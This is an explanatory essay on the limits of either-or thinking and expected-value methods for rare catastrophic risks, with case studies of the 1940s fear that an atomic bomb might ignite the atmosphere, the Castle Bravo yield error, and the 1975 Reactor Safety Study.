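# The limits of either-or reasoning and rational-choice methods in judging unlikely but catastrophic technological risks

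## Either-or thinking about risk, and what probability puts in its place

Some technologies carry a small or unknown chance of a disaster large enough to end or cripple civilisation. In 1942 physicists working towards the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the air, and people have since had similar arguments about nuclear reactors, particle colliders, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence. People in these arguments easily fall into either-or framing, which treats a question of degree, or one with several overlapping answers, as a choice between two exclusive answers. They assume that the disaster will happen or it won't, that the machine is safe or it isn't, and that the world should build the thing or ban it. The usual remedy is to give every outcome a probability and a value, then choose the option that does best on average. This removes some real mistakes, but it rests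 on assumptions that are hard to meet when the disaster has no precedent.

The worst of the outcomes at issue are existential catastrophes, events that cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, as would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The Black Death does not count because, although it killed perhaps a third of Europe's people and a tenth of the world's, the societies it struck survived and in time recovered. Nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The lack of past cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since people can only look back on a history in which extinction has not happened.

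### Five framings and a fallacy

Five either-or framings turn up again and again in disputes about such risks:

- It happens or it doesn't, so the odds are even: "Either the experiment destroys the Earth or it leaves the Earth alone, so the chance is one in two."
- Safe or unsafe: "Never mind the decimals, is the plant safe?"
- Ruin or no harm at all: "Either the new virus wipes us out or it turns out to be nothing."
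- One cause or another: "Which should we be afraid of, an accident or an attack?"
- Build or ban: "Either we go ahead with this technology or we outlaw it."

Some of these are false dilemmas, arguments that begin from a list of two options when more exist. The inference is usually valid, since B follows from "A or B" and "not A" whatever A and B are. The fault lies in the premise "A or B", and a distinction from logic helps explain it. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, such as "the reactor will release some radiation this year" and "the reactor will release none". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, such as "the reactor will release none of its radiation" and "the reactor will release all of it". Refuting a statement therefore proves its contradictory but does not prove a contrary.

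A false dilemma typically treats contraries, which can both be false, as contradictories, one of which must be true. Someone who shows that a nuclear war would leave survivors, and concludes that the world would recover without much harm, has made this mistake. A war that killed a billion people would neither wipe out humanity nor leave the world largely unharmed. "Build" and "ban" are also contraries, because a government can license a technology, delay it, confine it to a few laboratories or insist on safeguards. Ordinary language encourages the mistake by pairing opposites, and when time is short, people may be able to consider only two options.

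Framing a risk as either an accident or an attack is a mistake because the two are not even contraries. Both can happen, and one can set off the other. "Safe" and "unsafe" are contradictories once somebody has fixed a threshold, but a plant with a risk just under the threshold then gets the same label as one a thousand times safer. "It happens or it doesn't" is always true, but it doesn't follow that the two outcomes are equally likely.

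### What "50-50" means

This reasoning assigns probabilities by counting outcomes. If nothing favours one outcome over another, each of *n* outcomes gets 1/*n*. This works for a fair die, whose six faces are alike. For a disaster at a plant, the answer depends on how the outcomes are listed, even though the plant stays the same. If the list is "disaster" and "no disaster", the disaster gets 1/2. If the list has three ways for the disaster to happen (an operator's mistake, a faulty part, sabotage) and one way for it not to, each entry gets 1/4 and the disaster gets 3/4. If it has one way for the disaster to happen and nine ways for it not to, the disaster gets 1/10.

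A horse race shows why two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. If each of six horses had a one-in-two chance because it either wins or doesn't, their chances would add up to three. But they have to add up to one, because only one horse can win (leaving dead heats aside). A critic of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could use the same faulty reasoning to arrive at a one-in-two chance that the machine would destroy the Earth.

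People also say "50-50" without having calculated anything. When surveys asked people to estimate the probabilities of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, so many answered 50% that the answers made no sense as beliefs about the event. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found that this excess appeared with open-ended questions, where respondents supply their own number, and disappeared when respondents were given a scale with explicit options. They attributed it to some people using "50%" for the phrase "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. A follow-up, *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002), treated such answers as a practical problem for decision analysts, who need numbers that are really probabilities.

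*Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) later provided more direct evidence. In the study, 1,020 respondents judged their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then indicated whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. They were more likely to say they did not know when they had answered 50% than when they had given any other answer. The "don't know" answers were also worse estimates, since they tracked age, illness and visits to specialists less closely than the other answers did.

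Saying "50%" to mean "no idea" distorts averages of opinions about rare disasters. If ninety people put the chance at 1% and ten say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 5.9%, almost six times the informed respondents' estimate, while the median stays at 1%. The two meanings also call for different action. A real 50% chance of catastrophe would be a reason to drop nearly everything else, whereas not knowing the chance is a reason to investigate it.

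### Probability neglect

Some people take little notice of a probability even when they are given one. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) named this habit in *Probability Neglect* and argued that it is strongest for frightening outcomes, where people focus on how bad the outcome would be and hardly at all on how likely it is. He compares it with the ordinary theory of rational choice, which allows for caution. Under that theory, a person might pay $100 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, though the average loss is only 90 cents. But the theory cannot easily account for someone who would pay the same $100 when the chance is one in 100,000.

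The clearest evidence he cites is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment that carried some chance of a bad result. For one group the bad result was a $20 penalty, and the median payment rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance, roughly as the theory predicts. For another group it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and the median payment rose only from $7 to $10 over the same range.

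Sunstein's own experiment is less conclusive. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the cancer was described either plainly or gruesomely. With the plain description, the tenfold larger risk raised the average payment from $71.25 to $194.44, or by 173%. With the gruesome one, it rose from $132.95 to $241.30, or by 81%. The difference was in the direction Sunstein expected but was not statistically significant, so it gives only weak support to the claim about emotion. The evidence is stronger that payments rose much less than in proportion to the risk. Across both descriptions, students would pay on average only a little more than twice as much to eliminate a risk ten times as large.

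Sunstein treats the "safe or unsafe" framing as a form of the same neglect. In insurance experiments, people's responses fall into two groups. Below some threshold, they treat the chance of loss as zero and pay almost nothing, and above it they pay much more than the expected loss. They will also pay far more to reduce a risk from 0.01 to zero than from 0.04 to 0.03, although both reductions are the same size. When researchers in one study told people that the probability of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, about two a day for 55 years, that risk adds up to roughly 1%.

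Sunstein grants that an individual cannot fine-tune a response to every small hazard, and that rounding a one-in-500,000 risk down to zero may be perfectly sensible. A regulator cannot do the same, because across 200 million people that risk means about 400 victims. Sunstein also concedes that much of the evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions, and that markets probably discipline behaviour more than surveys do.

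Psychologists such as Paul Slovic raise a more basic objection. They argue that ordinary people have their own rationality, which considers whether those exposed chose the risk, whether they can control it, and whether it falls on the poor, all of which a death count leaves out. Sunstein agrees that people reasonably care about these things, but doubts that they explain most of the gap between experts and the public. The shock experiment supports his doubt. The shock was the same at 1% and at 99%, so concern about the kind of harm can't explain why the two prices were so close. He makes one large exception, for cases where nobody can assign a probability at all. In those cases, he thinks it may be reasonable to focus on the worst case.

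### What a stated probability adds

Words such as "unlikely" or "a real danger" can express degrees of risk without numbers, but people who agree on a phrase may mean very different odds by it. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The analyst Sherman Kent later asked colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from a 20% to an 80% chance.

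The same essay reports a survey from October 2005, when a strain of bird flu was causing alarm. Researchers asked public health experts and technology experts how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between humans within three years. Most of the health experts put the chance at around 10%. The technology experts gave higher figures, perhaps because they took the health experts' worry as a sign that the probability was high. But a 10% chance was enough to worry about, given an expected death rate of 15% among those infected. The pandemic did not come, which is consistent with a 10% forecast, but anyone who had taken the alarm to mean a 70% chance would have felt misled.

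Numerical forecasts can also be scored. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but a long run of forecasts can be tested for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. American rain forecasts pass this test. The foreign policy experts whose predictions Philip Tetlock collected over many years generally failed it because they were overconfident. Nobody can run the test on existential catastrophes, so the most anyone can do is test the same forecasters on smaller matters and hope that their skill carries over.

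Experts often resist giving numbers because a number looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. An American intelligence estimate on Iraq in 2007 declined to give precise ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". The worry is fair, but Issues in Science and Technology argues that decision-makers who are not told how confident the experts are will have to guess, and may guess too high or too low.

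### Causes that overlap

Even when people have put numbers on risks, they can combine them wrongly. The most common mistake is to add the probabilities of different causes, which seems natural when the causes are treated as either-or alternatives. Suppose a disaster has a 30% probability of coming about by accident, 40% by deliberate attack, and 50% through a breakdown of control. Adding these gives 120%, which cannot be a probability.

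Adding is correct only when no two of the events can happen together. Picture a hundred equally likely futures. The accident occurs in 30 of them, the attack in 40 and the breakdown in 50, but some futures contain two of these or all three, and the sum counts those futures more than once. If the three are independent (so that the occurrence of one makes the others neither more nor less likely), the easiest course is to work out the chance of escaping all of them:

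P(at least one) = 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79

So the chance of disaster is 79% if the three causes are independent, but they may not be. At one extreme, every future with an accident or an attack also has a breakdown, and the total is just the largest of the three figures, 50%. At the other extreme, the causes overlap as little as possible. Out of 100 futures, 50 then have a breakdown, another 40 have an attack, and an accident happens in the remaining 10 and in 20 of the others, for a total of 100%. The three figures alone therefore show only that the chance of disaster is between 50% and 100%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the causes are related.

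Overlap also limits how much a single remedy reduces the total risk. Breakdown of control is the most likely of the three routes, at 50%. But if the routes are independent, preventing it entirely lowers the total only from 79% to 58%, because an accident or an attack still happens in many of the futures where control would have broken down. Debates about which danger is "the real one" tend to lead people to close one route and leave the others open.

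### Expected value and its four assumptions

The rational-choice approach brings these pieces together into a rule for decisions. For each option, list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and a utility (a number for how good or bad it is), and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

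EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

"Expected utility" is the same sum with value measured on a utility scale. Take a project that is worth +10 if it goes well and carries a 1% chance of a disaster worth −2,000. Its expected value is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−2,000) = 9.9 − 20 = −10.1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so under this rule the project should not go ahead, even though it will almost certainly go well. A high probability of success is therefore not enough to justify a project.

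The project breaks even when the chance of disaster is about 1 in 201, or 0.5%, so disagreement about the probability matters when the estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure. In everyday speech both 1% and 0.1% are "very unlikely", but the project is worth pursuing at 0.1%, where its expected value is about +8, and not at 1%. The calculation can also compare options other than building or banning. Suppose safeguards reduce the value of success by 2, to +8, but cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The safeguarded project then has an expected value of about +6, which is better than either going ahead without safeguards or giving the project up.

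For the rule to give a sound answer, four things have to hold:

1. The list of outcomes is complete.
2. Each outcome has one probability.
3. One scale of value covers every outcome.
4. The right thing to maximise is the average.

Business sometimes comes close to meeting these conditions. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) observed that a businessman need not foresee how any particular venture will turn out if he knows every possible outcome and its probability. Over many ventures, his losses become a fixed cost, like rent.

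With an unprecedented technology, all four are open to doubt. An outcome that nobody has thought of is left out of the sum, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. People do not always choose as though they had a single probability in mind, and Daniel Ellsberg's experiment on bets with unknown odds is the classic evidence. The scale of value has to cover both a year's profits and the end of mankind, and the result in the example above depends on the figure of −2,000. If the disaster were worth only −200, the original project would have an expected value of +7.9.

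The average is also hard to apply to a project that is run only once. Someone who ran a hundred such projects, and could absorb the losses, would expect about one disaster and a total loss of about 1,010, so −10.1 per project is a fair description. Someone who runs only one will either gain 10 or lose 2,000. Knight thought an intelligent person would rarely treat a single gamble as completely separate from the other gambles in life, but he made an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life. Risking an existential catastrophe is the most extreme case of this exception, because nobody would be left to recoup the loss on later projects.

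Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not know it, generally because the situation is too close to unique to be grouped with others. He added that people facing a single case will still express their opinion as a probability, and will feel the same way about it as about any other probability.

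## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer called a small group of theorists to Berkeley to judge whether the United States could make an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) gives the traditional account that they soon decided it could and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb also relies on fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which takes enormous heat. Edward Teller, one of the group, wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He then asked whether that heat might also start fusion in the nitrogen of the air. If each burning patch of air could light the next, the fire would spread around the Earth.

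Most evidence of what happened next comes from memories recorded decades later. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting and later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called ignition "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem, found that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) says Oppenheimer travelled by train from Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says he left from Los Alamos in July 1943, but the earlier date fits Bethe's account better.

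Compton and Oppenheimer discussed the danger beside a lake in Michigan. According to Wiescher and Langanke's summary of Compton's later account, the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not burn. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that the team must never make the bombs unless it could firmly conclude that they would not explode the air or the sea. Work on the bomb continued while physicists investigated the danger. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton saw the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb physicists a separate laboratory.

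### How the fire would have to spread

The fullest surviving calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. Bethe said the physicists had settled the matter before the test, but LA-602 is the version outsiders can now follow.

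The argument compares two rates. Suppose a bomb has heated a patch of air so much that its nuclei collide violently. Some pairs of nitrogen nuclei overcome their electrical repulsion and fuse. The most important reaction turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), and releases 17.7 MeV, or million electronvolts, the unit physicists use for energies on this scale. The fragments strike other nuclei and help to keep the air hot. For each nitrogen nucleus, the energy gained per second is

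gain = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit of volume, Q is the energy released by each reaction, and ⟨σv⟩ is the average of the nuclei's relative speed v multiplied by their cross section σ. The cross section is the target area that one nucleus presents to another for a given reaction. The factor of one half prevents each pair from counting twice.

The losses come from electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and each time an electron swerves past a nucleus it gives off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and take their energy with them. The burning can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds the loss. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated a "safety factor":

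safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the safety factor is above 1, the patch cools and the fire dies, but below 1 the fire could grow. At the lower temperatures in their calculation, the patch loses far more energy than it gains, because few nuclei hit each other hard enough to fuse. The safety factor falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV. They called this the "only disquieting feature" of their result. A temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees, whereas Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air in a nuclear explosion at a few million degrees.

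A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before losing its energy, so most of the energy would escape from a much smaller region. A ball of air with a 57-metre radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV, not counting the electrons. That is roughly 23,000 megatons of TNT, more than a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb and about 460 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded. Only a small part of a real bomb's energy would heat the nuclei.

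An even bigger bomb would not help ignite the air either, because X-rays escaping a very large volume of hot air would hit electrons and take extra energy from them. This process is called Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton. The safety factor of 1.6 does not include this loss.

### Assuming the worst

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that the nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch, which gave a cross section of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In the more pessimistic of their two versions, they kept this value even for slow collisions, in which repulsion would nearly always hold the nuclei apart. They assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 MeV, although many would release less. They also began by assuming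 that the fragments would deposit all their energy where the reaction took place.

This method can support a firm conclusion without precise knowledge. If the fire goes out even when every nitrogen collision is assumed to be as dangerous as it could plausibly be, the actual danger doesn't matter. But the conclusion is only as good as the list of processes behind it, and the report's wording varied in how much certainty it expressed. Its abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, first says that no self-propagating reaction was "likely" to start at any temperature, and then that Compton scattering would make one "impossible". The report ended less confidently, allowing for a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way and calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory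 basis in experiment.

They also wrote that even if the reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock and the radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide. Anyone who asked only whether the whole atmosphere would catch fire would have missed this intermediate possibility.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to make the missing measurements. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, later said that for reasons of secrecy nobody had told them directly why the results mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the physicists found nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. This was good evidence that LA-602 had erred on the side of caution, but by then the United States had exploded atomic bombs in New Mexico, over two Japanese cities and in the Pacific. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October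 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts for the first test.

### Three in a million

The widely quoted number in this story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if calculation had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would vaporise the Earth. She added that the figures proved "slightly less" and the project went on.

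Three in a million is therefore a threshold, the highest risk Compton would accept. But Buck suggests in the next sentence that somebody calculated a risk just below it, and later writers turned the threshold into an estimate. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley reused the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of an "ultimate catastrophe". Bethe, in his rebuttal, quoted Dudley as putting the probability at slightly less than three in a million. Horgan wrote that Compton calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that risk.

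Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Nautilus gives a reason to doubt the interview itself, which is that many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, is more inclined to believe Buck. He infers that Compton probably did make the statement, because Compton never seems to have corrected it even though it made him look willing to risk humanity's future. This inference is reasonable but not strong, since Compton died in 1962, only three years after the article appeared.

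Whatever Compton said, Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the number. LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no result from which anyone could derive one. Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

A threshold is useful because, unlike the labels "safe" and "unsafe", it makes people state how much risk they would accept, and for what. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945. A three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, not counting everyone who would have lived later. Someone who feared a Nazi atomic bomb might have accepted that risk. Buck's article also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than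 to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, that rules out accepting any chance at all, which conflicts with the threshold.

To apply the threshold, the physicists would have needed a probability rather than a safety factor. A value of 1.6 means that the gain would have to be 60% higher than calculated for the fire to sustain itself at that temperature. To convert this into a probability, they would have had to know how likely it was that their rates were wrong by that much, that a bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV, and that the air could burn in a way they had overlooked.

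This last chance would also have had to be below three in a million, and no experience could have shown that it was. Suppose the physicists had a record of *n* comparable calculations, all of them correct. If such calculations fail with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at three in a million, that chance falls to 5% only when *n* is about a million. The physicists would therefore have needed about a million calculations without a mistake to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below Compton's limit. Nobody in any science has such a record. The debate over particle colliders later produced a formula for argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong.

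Bethe wrote in his reply to Dudley, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right that the laws of physics do not change from one test to the next, so nitrogen either can sustain a fire under given conditions or it can't. But a probability can also describe how sure people are entitled to be, and Bethe himself expressed a degree of confidence when he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" in 1942. Teller told Web of Stories that the Oak Ridge measurements and later calculations by the physicist Lowell Wood had improved the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". He offered these figures as loose expressions of confidence and did not explain how to calculate them.

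### The mistake at Castle Bravo

Physicists working on the same weapons made serious mistakes about nuclear reactions. In 1943 a team at Purdue University measured how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. One of the team recalled that Bethe "simply did not believe our results" for a time. More accurate measurements at Los Alamos in 1945–46 showed that this reaction was about a hundred times more likely than fusion between two deuterium nuclei. Its cross section peaks at 5 barns, more than twice what LA-602 assumed for the much larger nitrogen nuclei. The size of two nuclei therefore does not set a strict upper limit on how readily they react. Chadwick and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted the effect before measuring it.

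The United States discovered a more harmful mistake on 1 March 1954, when it tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 5 or 6 megatons, but it produced 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would split lithium-6 and produce tritium, which would then fuse with the deuterium in the fuel. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as practically inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, making extra tritium and leaving neutrons free to cause further reactions. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

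The designers had worked carefully, with better data than anyone had in 1942, but their estimate was still too low by a factor of about two and a half to three. If LA-602 had underestimated the gain by the same factor, the safety factor at 10 MeV would have fallen from 1.6 to around 0.6, and the calculation would no longer have ruled out ignition at that temperature.

The comparison with Bravo weakens the ignition calculation less than it seems to, because the two calculations had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate prediction they could make, which could err in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit on the gain. They had already assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction, so an overlooked reaction between two nitrogen nuclei, the closest equivalent of the lithium mistake, could hardly have raised the total.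 The thin margin also applied only at a temperature that no bomb could produce in enough air. An error by a factor of three would have made little difference at the temperatures that bombs do reach.

Physicists also erred in the other direction, by overestimating how easily fusion could be started. Bethe recalled that in 1942 the Berkeley group thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but later found this very difficult. The group had concluded that one method for a hydrogen bomb was "guaranteed to work", yet building such a bomb took another decade. Since fusion was so hard to start in specially prepared fuel, it was much less plausible that it would start by accident in air.

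The policy of exaggeration could not account for a process missing from the list. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 omitted one in which neutrons from the bomb strike nitrogen nuclei and turn them into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The reaction releases too little energy to help set the air on fire, but if it had released more, LA-602's generous assumptions about nitrogen fusion would have given no protection.

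## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the accidents that followed

Unlike the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition, engineers who built nuclear power plants could not try to show that a disaster was impossible, because they knew how one could happen. After a reactor shuts down, the fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel melts at about 5,000°F, and a molten core can release large amounts of radioactivity.

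Through the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, applied an either-or rule to reactor accidents. A plant had to withstand every "credible" accident, but its designers could ignore "incredible" ones, however severe. Engineers decided by judgement which accidents were credible. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the AEC's successor, gives the loss of outside electricity as an example of a credible accident and a meteor strike as an example of an incredible one. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) adds that the AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million.

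The AEC had little evidence for such figures. WASH-740, a study it published in 1957, found that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. After polling experts, the AEC put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some experts refused to give a number at all. A 1965 update, which the AEC did not publish, estimated even worse consequences because reactors had grown. One contractor's estimate from operating data showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years. Another estimate put the annual chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

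In 1966 reviewers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building, the sealed shell around it. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that engineers had relied on containment to ensure that even the worst accident would have no consequences. Now they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable, which required a probability they could defend. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the unpublished update, the AEC promised a new study instead. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead about 60 experts. They finished in October 1975, after the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation.

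### Event trees and fault trees

American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melt, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of a melt from failures it could count, such as those of valves, pumps and power supplies. It used two kinds of diagram to do this.

An event tree traces what can follow an initial failure, such as a broken pipe. It branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails in one break out of 100, and containment fails in one meltdown out of 10. The chance per year of a meltdown by this route is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, and the chance of a meltdown with a large radioactive release is one in a million.

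A fault tree supplies the probabilities for the branches. It works backwards from a failure, such as "emergency cooling does not work", to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. If every part in a group must fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure, provided the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small. Wellock calls joining the two diagrams the study's key innovation. It kept unlikely accidents in the calculation with a small weight, whereas the old rule would have excluded them.

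### Two pumps and a shared cause

The multiplication is the weakest step. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which could do the job alone, and each fails once in every 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a mechanic who services them in the same wrong way. The chance of a double failure from that source alone is

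1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

Double failures from separate causes add less than one in a million to this one-in-10,000 chance, so the pair is about a hundred times more likely to fail than first calculated. When one event disables several safeguards that analysts had counted as independent, it is called a common-cause failure. A third identical pump would hardly help if the same mechanic services all three. The risk would stay at about one in 10,000, rather than falling to the one in a billion calculated by assuming independence. A pump with a different design, power source and maintenance crew would help much more.

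Before the study, engineers already disagreed about common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several safety devices. General Electric put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who later recruited Rasmussen, called that figure "nonsense". E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, allowed for common causes and estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were needed. One manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

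### One melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a melt each year, or about 18% over 40 years. The estimate was about 50 times higher than the industry's previous customary figure of one in a million per reactor-year.

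The Reactor Safety Study also estimated that most core melts would be much less harmful. It calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. The most likely result of a melt was less than one death. The chance of an accident that soon killed ten or more people was one in three million per reactor-year, so only about one melt in 150 would be that bad. The worst case calculated was 3,300 early deaths, with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

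The executive summary compared these figures with everyday dangers. An American's chance of dying in a given year was one in 4,000 from a motor accident, one in two million from lightning and one in five billion from an accident at any of the 100 reactors. A reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many, about once in a million years.

Comparisons like these are useful to someone who can only think of a plant as "safe" or "unsafe", but they had two faults. They counted only people who died soon after the accident, although the study's own estimate for a one-in-a-million accident included about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. The summary also compared road deaths, which officials count every year, with a calculation about events that had never happened. It gave the reactor probabilities an error range of a factor of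 five in either direction, which soon became the main point of dispute.

### The Lewis review and the industry's reply

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method and recommended that the regulator use it more widely, but they were much less satisfied with the numbers. According to Bartel, the study's faults included optimistic assumptions about evacuation, poor treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error, and no analysis of accidents at less than full power. The study team had also examined only two reactors in detail.

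Some of these faults raised the study's estimate of the risk and others lowered it. In January 1979, Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to believe the study had either overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had "greatly understated the uncertainty". Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, said on the same programme that nobody could now rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he added that they might not be. John Taylor of the reactor maker Westinghouse replied that plants relied on engineering standards older than the study, and that the method was best used to compare risks and set priorities.

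Understating the uncertainty matters to anyone judging nuclear power by its expected value, even if the central estimate is right. Suppose the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The average of the two possible rates, one in 200,000 and one in 2,000, is about one in 4,000. This is five times the central estimate, because the higher rate is much further above that estimate than the lower rate is below it.

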